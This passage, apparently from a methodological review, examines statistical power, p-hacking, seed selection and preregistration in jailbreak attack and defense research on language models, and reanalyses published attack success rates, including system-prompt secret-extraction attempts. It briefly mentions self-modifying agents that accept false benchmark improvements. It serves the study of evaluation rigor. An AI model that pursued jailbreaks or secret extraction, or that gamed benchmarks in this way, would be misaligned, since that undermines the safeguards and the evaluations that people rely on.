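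Their example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on the sex ratio at birth indicated that a true difference above 1 point was very unlikely. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

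A power calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study. Using the observed gap instead is circular, because a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 then gives a power of about 50%, whatever the true effect size. For a new defense, researchers could look at how much similar defenses gained in independent tests, or calculate power for a range of gaps.

Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) argue in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* that the exaggeration ratio overstates the bias from selecting significant results. The ratio averages the estimates' absolute values, so it exceeds 1 at low power even if researchers keep every result. In simulated clinical trials, they averaged the signed estimates instead and found that significant estimates averaged 1.13 times the true effect at 80% power, 1.41 times at 50% and 2.86 times at 10%. Using signed estimates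 matters mainly at very low power, where the exaggeration is large either way.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues more broadly that these ratios don't help researchers design or interpret a study, and that they should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about. For X and Y, researchers might require evidence that the gap is above 3 points, not just above zero. With a standard error of 5 points, the measured gap would then have to be about 13 points instead of 10. This would stop researchers from presenting a trivial difference as important, but it requires larger experiments, and a gap that barely passes would still tend to be an overestimate.

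### Power analyses in language research and safety testing

Low power was common in language research before jailbreaks existed. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined papers claiming improvements on GLUE, then a popular collection of language tasks. They estimated each task's minimum detectable effect from the size of its test set and how often strong models agreed with each other.

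| GLUE task | Test items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

Across the tasks, Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of past comparisons had adequate power, and estimated that about 51% of the reported improvements would have been significant. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test. The researchers based their estimates on regressions because they did not have the original models' outputs. Studies in which people rated a model's text had even less power. The most common design, with 100 items and three raters for each, could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the rating scale.

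Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which works for any test:

1. Assume true rates for both methods and how often they fail on the same prompts.
2. Generate an artificial set of results from these assumptions.
3. Run the planned significance test on it.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

Some recent safety studies have planned their sample sizes in advance. Weng and colleagues chose 300 records from one benchmark to have more than 85% power to detect a 5-point rise in the rate of changed verdicts when they reworded a judge's policy. They took another 200 from a second benchmark, enough to detect a 7-point rise with 80% power. The largest effect they found, about 9 points, was bigger than either of these.

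*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned to compare how models with and without an added safety layer respond to conversations that involve risk. It calculated that a paired test would need at least 197 conversations per model. The assumed effect is about the size of a change from 40% to 50%, for which the first table gives 190 paired prompts. That minimum therefore holds only if outcomes with and without the layer correlate at about 0.5. If they were uncorrelated, the study would need nearly 400 conversations.

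*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) used simulation to estimate power. Because a small pilot can exaggerate an effect, the researchers repeated the calculation with smaller effects. At 75% of the pilot's effect, 608 attack sequences gave 80% power, and at 50%, 1,216 were needed. After excluding 24% of the data, they had 501 sequences, which gave more than 93% power if the true effect was as large as the pilot's, but less than 80% if it was half as large.

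Researchers can also use a power analysis to choose the number of repetitions. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play five games against one another. The share of model pairs they could tell apart leveled off at about 150 runs, whereas earlier work on ordinary question-and-answer tests found that about five were enough. They used 300 runs to compare the models. To keep the cost manageable, they ran only one seed for methods that spend 300 rounds learning which model to use.

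### The objection from cost

Researchers who attack models have a similar problem. Testing two defenses with GCG on 100 prompts each takes about 51 million forward passes by Beyer and colleagues' estimate. With 680 prompts each, it would take about 350 million. PAIR needs fewer, but still up to 60,000 per prompt, because the target and the attacking model each generate up to 60 answers of 500 tokens. Testing a claim about training methods multiplies these totals by the number of training runs.

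Beyer and colleagues favor larger prompt sets but also give reasons to use small ones. Small sets let researchers try ideas quickly, let groups with little computing power take part, and are enough when the effect is large. They also cite a study in which 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted a model's score on a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions. But such a subset only estimates the score on the full test, so if a full safety benchmark has 400 prompts, using a subset doesn't remove the noise from having only 400.

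The cost of experiments justifies using small ones to look for large effects, but not claiming a 5-point improvement from an experiment that can only detect differences of 14 points or more. There are also several ways to get more statistical power from the same budget.

Pairing halves the number of prompts needed if outcomes correlate at 0.5, and it requires no additional attacks when both defenses already face the same prompts. With GCG, sampling ten answers per prompt instead of one adds less than 2% to the computation. In the example above, it lowers the minimum detectable effect from 11.6 points to 6.0, though the gain is smaller if most of the noise comes from the search. Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG achieves substantial success rates with far fewer steps than its default. Researchers could run shorter attacks on more prompts, but they would be testing against a weaker attacker.

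Testing in stages saves effort when a difference is obvious or absent. Arcuschin and colleagues tested for biases on growing samples and stopped early when the evidence was strong enough, or when the chance of ever reaching significance fell below 1%. This saved roughly a third of the model calls needed to test everything. To control the false positive rate, they used a much stricter threshold at first. For a single comparison at the usual 5% level, a first look halfway through would require a p-value below about 0.006.

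Published results can sometimes replace a new pilot study when planning an experiment. Qiu used public results from ten earlier systems on a programming benchmark to predict how much a score would vary if its tasks came from only a few code repositories. The predictions were within 3% of the median for 119 other systems when the tasks came from two or more repositories. Using three earlier systems worked almost as well as using ten. Forty tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 chosen at random. Individual systems differed from the median, so such a forecast is only a starting point.

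Shared prompt sets reduce duplicated work. Beyer and colleagues point out that when each paper tests its own subset, later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on that subset, which adds to the field's total work. They suggest that benchmarks include small predefined subsets for attacks that need a lot of compute. If researchers also published the outcome on every prompt, others could make paired comparisons without repeating the attacks, as long as the set-up and judge were the same.

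Groups can also pool their results. If two groups each test X and Y on a different 100 prompts from the same population, each has about 52% power without pairing, but together they have 80%. This works only if the groups publish every result, significant or not, as Jaksic and colleagues urge. If they publish only significant results, the pooled estimate is an average of exaggerated estimates.

Researchers who can't do any of this can make a narrower claim. With 100 prompts and five answers to each, the experiment on X and Y can detect a gap of 4.7 points if the claim covers only those prompts and checkpoints, compared with 6.8 points if it extends to new prompts. Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate is also easier than comparing two models. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, and the prompts are independent, its harm rate on similar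 prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a test on the same prompts would have little chance of detecting a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

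## Choices made after seeing the data, and preregistration

A power calculation assumes that researchers plan one comparison, run it and report it. In practice they often try several and report the one that looks best. If they run 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and there is no real difference in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Each p-value is correct for its own test, but the smallest of the 14 can't be interpreted as if the researchers had planned only that test.

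Statisticians call this p-hacking, whether or not the researchers intend to mislead anyone. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe how Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell kept reanalyzing its data on eating habits until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of the lab's papers. Running only one test doesn't prevent p-hacking if the researchers chose the data or the measure after looking at the results. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), studies of language models are especially vulnerable to p-hacking because researchers can vary their prompts without limit.

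### How many choices a paper contains

In a typical attack or defense paper, the researchers choose the prompts, the judge, the seed, when to stop training or searching, the baselines' settings and which models to report. With three options each for the prompts, the judge and the model, five seeds, and two options each for the stopping point and the baselines' settings, there are 540 versions of the same comparison. Their results are highly correlated, so they give far fewer than 540 independent chances of a lucky result, but the version most favorable to the new method will usually overstate how well it works.

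Two of these choices are enough to change the winner in the data from Nguyen and colleagues. They tested eight attacks on three models with three judges, which gives nine rankings. Six of the eight attacks come first, or tie for first, in at least one ranking. The inventor of any of these six could have published a table in which it won, without altering a single number. (Some attacks may really work better on some models, and the attacks also had unequal numbers of tries.)

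Niloy and Rahaman disclose several choices of this kind. After they had the language-model judge's results, they decided to count partly harmful answers as successes. This gives an overall success rate of 29.1%, compared with 2.6% if only fully harmful answers count. They tested defenses on the first ten prompts from each of two attack families, using two models they describe as having high success rates. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest rate of the seven models under the faulty rule-based judge but the second lowest under the main judge. Nothing suggests that they made these choices to get a particular result, and readers can assess the effect only because the paper reports them.

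### The best of five seeds

Suppose a new defense and a baseline are equally good, and retraining either one moves its attack success rate by a standard deviation of 3 points. Researchers train the baseline once, train the new defense several times, and report only its best run. Their test correctly allows for variation between training runs, so a gap must exceed 8.3 points to be significant. If the results follow a normal distribution, this is what happens:

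| Seeds tried for the new defense | Average false lead | Chance that it beats the baseline | Chance of a significant win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 83% | 9% |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 91% | 14% |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 95% | 21% |

With five seeds, the new defense's best run beats the baseline unless the baseline's only run is the best of all six. The false positive rate rises less than fivefold because all five runs are compared with the same baseline result.

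Most papers use a test that ignores variation between training runs, which makes the problem much worse. With 1,000 fresh prompts for each checkpoint and an average success rate of 20%, the new defense would appear significantly better under such a test 22% of the time with one seed each, and 53% of the time with the best of five.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much picking the best seed raises AUC across nearly 2,000 datasets. AUC is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For random forests, which use random choices, reporting the best of 10 seeds instead of the average raised AUC by 0.016, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it gives the same result with every seed.

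Gains from selection can be larger than the improvements that papers report. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined Orcetra, a program that automatically builds classifiers and whose reported score was the best of many candidates' scores on the test data. On 78% of 382 datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best rival was smaller than the estimated gain from this selection. The 78% is probably somewhat too high, because the estimate approximates the gain from taking the best of *K* results as √(2 ln *K*) standard deviations. For 20 candidates, this gives 2.4 standard deviations, while the exact figure is 1.9.

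Researchers can also favor a new method by tuning it more carefully than its rivals, as Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. This can distort a comparison far more than picking a seed does. The bijection attack tested by Maple and colleagues scored 81% on Mistral-7B at its best setting and 16% at an average one, so a rival could appear to beat it by dozens of points just because nobody had looked for a good setting. To avoid this, researchers can try the same number of settings for each method on a separate set of development prompts, then test only the chosen settings on the final prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) applies common rules to all the attacks and defenses it compares. For example, it gives GCG and a related attack five suffixes each.

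### Correcting for many tests

If researchers report every test they ran, they or their readers can correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by that number, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer significant results. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

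The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For *m* tests, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and counts the tests with the *k* smallest p-values as significant.

Recalculating the p-values for Niloy and Rahaman's 21 uncorrected comparisons from their published rates reproduces the 14 significant differences and shows how many survive:

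| Correction | What it keeps at or below 5% | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | the chance of a false positive in each test | 14 |
| Bonferroni | the chance of any false positive | 9 |
| Holm | the chance of any false positive | 9 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | the expected share of false positives among significant results | 13 |

All six comparisons that involve Mistral-7B, by far the weakest model, remain significant under every correction. Under Holm's method, the tenth pair narrowly fails to reach significance, with a p-value of 0.0046 against a threshold of 0.0042. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't hold for every kind of dependence between tests, and comparisons that share models are dependent. A stricter version that holds for any dependence leaves 11 pairs significant.

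The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. Holm's method suits a paper that tests a defense against five rivals and will report any win, because a single false positive would produce a false claim. If the paper claims only that the defense beats all five, it needs no correction, since every test has to succeed. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, such as choosing a few of 91 jailbreak templates for further study, where some false positives do little harm.

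Strict corrections also discard real improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a benchmark. Over 30 runs, keeping the best-scoring change improved the agents by an average of 7.04 points on separate data, even though some accepted changes were false improvements. A Bonferroni-style rule improved them by only 2.35 points, and in some runs it accepted no changes.

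No correction for multiple testing works if the researchers leave out some of the tests they ran. A reader who sees one p-value of 0.03 can't tell whether it came from the only test or was the lowest of 540.

### Preregistration and registered reports

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, define preregistration as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before you carry out a study. Researchers usually file the plan with a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records the date. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan and decide whether to accept the paper before any results exist.

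Preregistration separates confirmatory tests, which the researchers planned, from exploratory ones, which they thought of later and may still run. Researchers can still leave a disappointing result unpublished, but others can see from the public entry that the study was planned. Registered reports go further, because the decision to publish no longer depends on the outcome. Neither practice fixes a biased judge or too small a sample, such as 100 prompts, but reviewers of a registered report can object to such flaws while there is still time to fix them.

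Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage preregistration form for machine learning. Before training, researchers record the question, the test data, the measure of success and the baselines. They can then develop the model freely, but before testing it they record its final settings and whether they have already used the test data. For a jailbreak defense, researchers would record the harmful requests, the judge, the attacks and the effort allowed for tuning each baseline defense in the first stage, and the checkpoint in the second.

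When six doctoral students tried the form, Hofman and colleagues asked what they would do if the test result were worse than expected. Three described steps that reused the test data, such as changing the settings and testing again. Unless researchers report this, the final score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data.

### Use in machine learning and AI safety

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. *The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues) describes the format, in which researchers submit a paper without results and run the experiments only after reviewers accept the plan. The first workshop's proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers, two of them on model robustness. The second workshop's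 proceedings followed in 2022. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) says that the workshops apparently led to neither publications nor a change in practice. It overlooks the proceedings, but the workshops don't seem to have made preregistration normal in the field.

Several language-model safety studies from 2026 were preregistered. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), on safety instructions in groups of AI agents, registered three of its four studies on OSF and labeled the other exploratory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also registered three of its four studies. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) placed its decision rules in a public code repository and recorded later changes as dated amendments.

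OpenAI's forecasts of model misbehavior show why registration dates matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model continue real conversations between users and an earlier model, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. On April 20, they registered new forecasts from an improved method, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

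One hypothesis was that these forecasts would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The March version gives a p-value of 0.13 and the April version 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had made the rival forecasts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues state that the corrected result is not confirmatory even though it is below 0.05. Without the registration, readers would probably have seen only the 0.047. The researchers' other comparison, with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model, did not support the new method (p = 0.66).

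### Which predictions failed

Chang and colleagues, whose 150 models supplied much of the evidence on training noise, registered each prediction before the experiment, along with a rule for reading the result. The main text of their paper reports 17 registered predictions and checks, of which three failed:

- They expected the data recipe to affect which jailbreaks work at least as much as the pretraining run does. The opposite was true, and this became the paper's main finding.
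- They expected the effect of the pretraining run to shrink steadily as models grew, but it was slightly larger in the middle size than in the smallest.
- They expected models to be more alike if their pretraining runs shared either the initial weights or the data order, but neither helped.

The appendices report more failed predictions. For instance, measuring the base model before safety training barely helped predict how a run would differ from others on the same data. The paper also lists 11 changes to the registered plans and 11 analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. In one case, they had planned to stop and find the cause if their post-training did not match a published model closely enough. It failed to do so on one of seven prompt sources, and they continued before finding the cause.

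Chang and colleagues predicted that when two jailbreak templates differ by 2 to 5 points, their order would reverse in at least 25% of comparisons between pretraining runs, and at least twice as often as between models from the same run. The results were 58.5% and 18.6%. The prediction passed easily, but for a bad reason, because the registered rule itself produces reversals. It measured the 2 to 5 points on an average over six models that included the two being compared. If one template has a large lead on one of those two models and the average difference is small, the other template must tend to do better on the remaining models.

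When the researchers measured the gap on one model instead, the rates were 43.4% and 29.3%, so reversals were only about 1.5 times as common between runs. This exploratory analysis is better than the planned one, which exaggerated the result. The registration lets readers see both.

Chang and colleagues also guarded against selection within an analysis. They used half of a model's answers to find the prompts that worked best on it and measured those prompts' success rate on the other half, so a prompt selected through luck in the first half did not have its measured success rate inflated by that luck.

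### Objections and alternatives

Much attack research is exploratory, and researchers can't preregister a jailbreak they haven't discovered yet. Nor do they need preregistration to show that a new attack works, since one genuine success is enough. But a defense paper implicitly claims protection against attacks in general, as *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out. A claim that one attack is usually better than another is also general, so it needs a confirmatory test.

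Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical or legal systems. They argue that in most language research, experiments are easy to repeat and others soon correct errors, while extra paperwork discourages risky ideas. By their standard, a claim that a defense is good enough to deploy seems a strong candidate for preregistration, since a company might rely on it before anyone repeats the test.

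A plan that fixed every detail of the attack would test only a weak attacker, because attackers adapt to each defense. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the method of tuning instead of the final settings. A plan could give the attackers a week and a fixed amount of computation per defense, let them change anything while they work on development prompts, and then require one run of the finished attack on new prompts.

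A registration date is a weaker safeguard for language-model experiments than for medical trials, which researchers register before they recruit the first patient. A language-model experiment may take only an afternoon, so someone could run it, see the result and then register the "prediction". Some studies also rely on private records. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) kept its plan in a private repository and acknowledges that no outside party recorded the time. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" refers to local files. A public registry proves when a plan existed, but not that the researchers hadn't yet seen the data. Researchers can only declare what they had seen, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) does so by listing the results already known when it submitted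 its plan to OSF.

Thomas and colleagues propose a plan that is harder to cheat, which is to register the whole experiment and then run it on the first suitable model that a developer releases afterwards. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with no true effect. About 73% of the combinations that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next. That figure is less impressive for one of the tasks, where a false effect meant at least 53 answers out of 100 in one direction. If the answers were coin flips, a new test would fall short of 53 about 69% of the time, even on the same model. The logic of the plan still holds, because nobody can tune an attack to a model that doesn't exist yet. The plan also adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was only ten days.

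A simpler alternative is to explore on one set of prompts and confirm on another. If the researchers make all their choices on the first set and run one test on the second, the p-value is valid for those checkpoints however many versions they tried. For many papers this would give most of the benefit of preregistration. If prompts are scarce, though, splitting them can lose a lot of power. An unpaired test comparing failure rates of 10% and 20% has 80% power with 200 prompts, but 52% if half of them are held back. The method also works only if the researchers use the second set once, which is easier to check if they publish a short plan.

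Fresh prompts don't correct for selection among training runs. If researchers pick the best of five runs, that checkpoint may really be 3.5 points better than average and stay better on new prompts. This is fine for a company that will release that checkpoint, but misleading as evidence for the training method. Confirming the method also requires fresh seeds. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, reserved three seeds for this purpose before training began, and the researchers have trained those models but not evaluated them. For defenses X and Y, researchers could settle the recipes on development prompts, register the judge, the attack budget and a single test, and then train each defense with five new seeds.

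## How often published gains exceed the noise

No study appears to have counted how many attack and defense papers report gains larger than chance would produce. The closest estimate is for ordinary language tasks, where Card and colleagues calculated that about half of the improvements claimed on the GLUE benchmark would have been statistically significant. The evidence for jailbreak research is indirect and comes from reviews of published papers and attempts to repeat or reanalyze their results.

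Several studies have counted flaws in computer security research, but not how often published gains exceed the noise. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes two of these studies. Olszewski and colleagues assessed the reproducibility of nearly 750 papers on AI and security. Arp and colleagues checked 30 security papers from 2011 to 2021 for ten common flaws and found sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, in 90% of them.

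*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) is a similar review of research on language models and security. Fifteen researchers read 72 papers from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of the papers concerned the safety and security of the models themselves. The reviewers looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

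None of the nine pitfalls concerns seeds, sample size or significance tests. A paper could compare two defenses once on 20 prompts without falling into any of them. The closest are using a language model's labels without checking them, which lets in judge errors, and using one fixed prompt for every model, which makes results depend on its wording. The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact version of a model. 53 of the 72 papers did this throughout, and none discussed it. This makes it hard for others to check whether a gain was luck, because a different result could come from a different model.

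### What papers report about uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those benchmarks cover all kinds of abilities, so the share in jailbreak research could differ. Beyer and colleagues also describe uncertainty estimates as rare in safety evaluations, though they give no count.

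The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, reprinted in *SECA* (2025), authors should answer yes if they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. If a paper doesn't state the source of variation, readers can't tell whether an error bar covers new seeds, new prompts or both.

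Authors who leave out error bars have to justify it. *VERA* (2025), which presents a jailbreak method, says that running several seeds "would be too expensive" and that "many well-known works within Jailbreaking also do not include error bars". A defense paper, *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025), cites its "extensive experiments across a wide range of diverse attacks and settings". *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants through poisoned training data. It measures success on 1,000 prompts or image-text pairs but doesn't repeat the training, again because of the cost.

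Researchers can calculate an interval for prompt noise from the success rate and number of prompts they already have. Cost is a good reason not to train a model five times, but it doesn't explain leaving out this interval. Testing many attacks is useful, but if they all target the same checkpoint, a lucky training run can improve all the results together. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so *Token by Token, Compromised* probably measured its own checkpoints well. How much its results would change with retraining is unknown.

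Some recent papers do more to check their results. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives intervals for its rates and had three people check a subset of the judge's labels. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested five safety filters for models that read both images and text, using eleven attacks and 100 harmful behaviors. Each figure in its main table came from a single run, so the researchers repeated the whole experiment twice. Before seeing the new results, they wrote down how they would decide three questions: how far the rates drifted, whether the main conclusion held in every run, and whether each important comparison kept its direction.

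The repetition also exposed a mistake in an earlier version of the table, where one run used corrected attack code and the other two used the old code. The correction caused part of what had looked like run-to-run noise.

### A reanalysis of OpenAI's o1

Beyer and colleagues' reanalysis of OpenAI's o1 model shows how much a published gain can depend on the test set and the judge. OpenAI trained o1 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The company claimed in 2024 that o1 gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals, but on a public set of harmless requests, o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not statistically significant.

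The evidence that o1 was safer than Claude looked much stronger on harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that o1 responded safely to 274 of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT and Claude to 247, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. But those counts came from an automated judge. OpenAI's appendix also reported human labels, under which o1 was safe on 92% of requests and Claude on 90%, a gap with a p-value of about 0.38.

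The judge had underrated both models, Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by 4.5, so most of o1's measured lead came from the difference between these errors. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's overall finding sound because larger internal tests support it. They object that the finding could not have been established with the public prompt sets alone, which are all that most academic researchers have.

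### Reproducing thirty attacks

A gain due to luck should shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a system in which language models read a jailbreak paper, write code for the attack and check the code against the paper. They reproduced 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the original code, and matched the original test conditions as closely as possible. On average, the reproduced success rates were 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

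That average is biased upward because the system made a second attempt at the code when a reproduced attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, but didn't recheck attacks that exceeded theirs. Six attacks got a second attempt. Without the second attempts, the average would have been 1 to 2 points below the published rates, which is still close.

Individual attacks differed more, from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, with an average absolute gap of nearly 6 points. Chance could explain much of this. If two groups each tested an attack with a true success rate of 80% on 50 prompts, and their errors were independent, their results would differ by 6.4 points on average. The study is therefore good evidence that published attacks usually work about as well as reported, at least on the model originally tested.

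Fang and colleagues reproduced the success rates of 30 attacks, not each attack's lead over its rivals, so their results are weaker evidence that a new attack beats an older one. The gaps between reproduced and published rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the gaps for two attacks are independent, reproducing both would typically change the difference between their success rates by about 11 points, which is larger than many published leads.

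Access to the original code also makes a large difference to measured success rates. For five selected attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions written from the paper alone with versions written from the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Researchers who rebuild a rival attack from its description could therefore report a gain of about 20 points over it only because their copy works badly.

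### An audit of eight comparisons

The table below is an original calculation from published rates. It covers comparisons in three sources from 2025 and 2026 that report yes-or-no success rates and the number of trials, and that use the same kind of test for both sides. For rankings of attacks, it compares the top two on each model. For models that a developer has updated, it compares the oldest and newest versions tested. If a study used several judges, the table uses the results from the language-model judge.

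The attack rankings come from Nguyen and colleagues, who used 50 requests per model. Evertz and colleagues gave OpenAI's models a secret key, told them not to reveal it, and then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The last comparison uses Beyer and colleagues' counts for o1 and Claude.

The intervals combine the Wilson intervals for the two rates, a method that works even when a rate is near 0% or 100%. They treat the two rates as independent because the sources don't give results for each prompt. The last column adds a standard deviation of 3 points per model for variation from retraining, roughly what Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest.

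| Source | Comparison, higher rate first | Attack success rates | Trials per side | Gap in points (95% interval) | Clears prompt noise | Also clears training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2: DeepInception, persuasion | 30%, 22% | 50 | 8 (−9 to 25) | no | no |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna: persuasion, AutoDAN | 100%, 64% | 50 | 36 (22 to 50) | yes | yes |
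| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3: DeepInception, AutoDAN | 50%, 46% | 50 | 4 (−15 to 23) | no | no |
| Evertz and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo: January 2024, November 2023 | 16.1%, 4.6% | 1,000 | 11.5 (8.9 to 14.1) | yes | yes |
| Evertz and colleagues | GPT-4: March 2023, June 2023 | 9.6%, 8.1% | 1,000 | 1.5 (−1.0 to 4.0) | no | no |
| Evertz and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo: April 2024, November 2023 | 2.3%, 1.8% | 1,000 | 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) | no | no |
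| Evertz and colleagues | GPT-4o: May 2024, November 2024 | 1.0%, 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.7) | yes | no |
| Beyer and colleagues | Harmful requests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | 21.1%, 12.5% | 313 | 8.6 (2.8 to 14.4) | yes | no |

Four of the eight gaps exceed prompt noise, and two of those also exceed the assumed training noise. We can't estimate what share of the field's results would exceed the noise from eight comparisons in three sources, especially since two of the sources are studies of evaluation problems and the third includes an experiment on them. The comparisons do suggest which kinds of claims are fragile.

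On Llama 2 and Qwen3, the best attack's lead over the runner-up is well within prompt noise, and a paired test wouldn't make either lead significant. Even if DeepInception had broken every request that persuasion broke on Llama 2, plus four others, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.125. On Qwen3, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues state that they don't claim statistical significance, but a reader who picks an attack from such a table may not notice.

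The persuasion attack's 36-point lead over AutoDAN on Vicuna is far beyond chance, but the number of tries could account for all of it. The persuasion attack produced five answers per request and kept the best, while AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts by a genetic search, produced one final answer. An attack that works on 64% of single answers would succeed on 99.4% of requests in five independent tries.

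Evertz and colleagues call the differences between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo significant variability and those for the other models "smaller but still notable". The calculation supports them on GPT-3.5 Turbo but gives no good reason to think that the versions of GPT-4 or of GPT-4 Turbo differ. For GPT-4o, the result depends on about ten successes against two. The 1,000 attempts are also not fully independent, because they come from only 16 kinds of attack. If attempts of the same kind had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be about 2.7 times as large. The GPT-3.5 Turbo gap would still be 3.2 standard errors, but the GPT-4o gap would be less than 1.

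Training noise doesn't matter to a company choosing between two finished versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it does to anyone who concludes from the o1 result that deliberative alignment is a better training method. The o1 gap would remain significant if retraining moved each model's rate by 2.1 points, Chang and colleagues' figure for post-training seeds, but not if it moved by 3. (It would also be hard to credit the method, since o1 and Claude differ in far more than their safety training.)

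Assuming 3 points is too pessimistic for GPT-4o, because a success rate near 1% can't vary that much. But the gap would stay significant only if retraining moved each rate by less than about 0.16 points.

Published results are also a selected sample. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that successful new attacks and large effects are attractive to publish, while failed attacks and failed replications may never appear. Even a complete count of significant results would therefore overstate how many are real. Training noise alone reversed the ranking in 23.4% of Chang and colleagues' comparisons of single models.

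### Gains far larger than the noise

Many results in this field are too large for chance to matter. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a defense against attackers who fine-tune a model on harmful examples. SEAM trains the model so that learning from harmful examples also damages its general abilities. The model still refuses harmful requests after light fine-tuning by an attacker, but produces gibberish if the fine-tuning is heavy.

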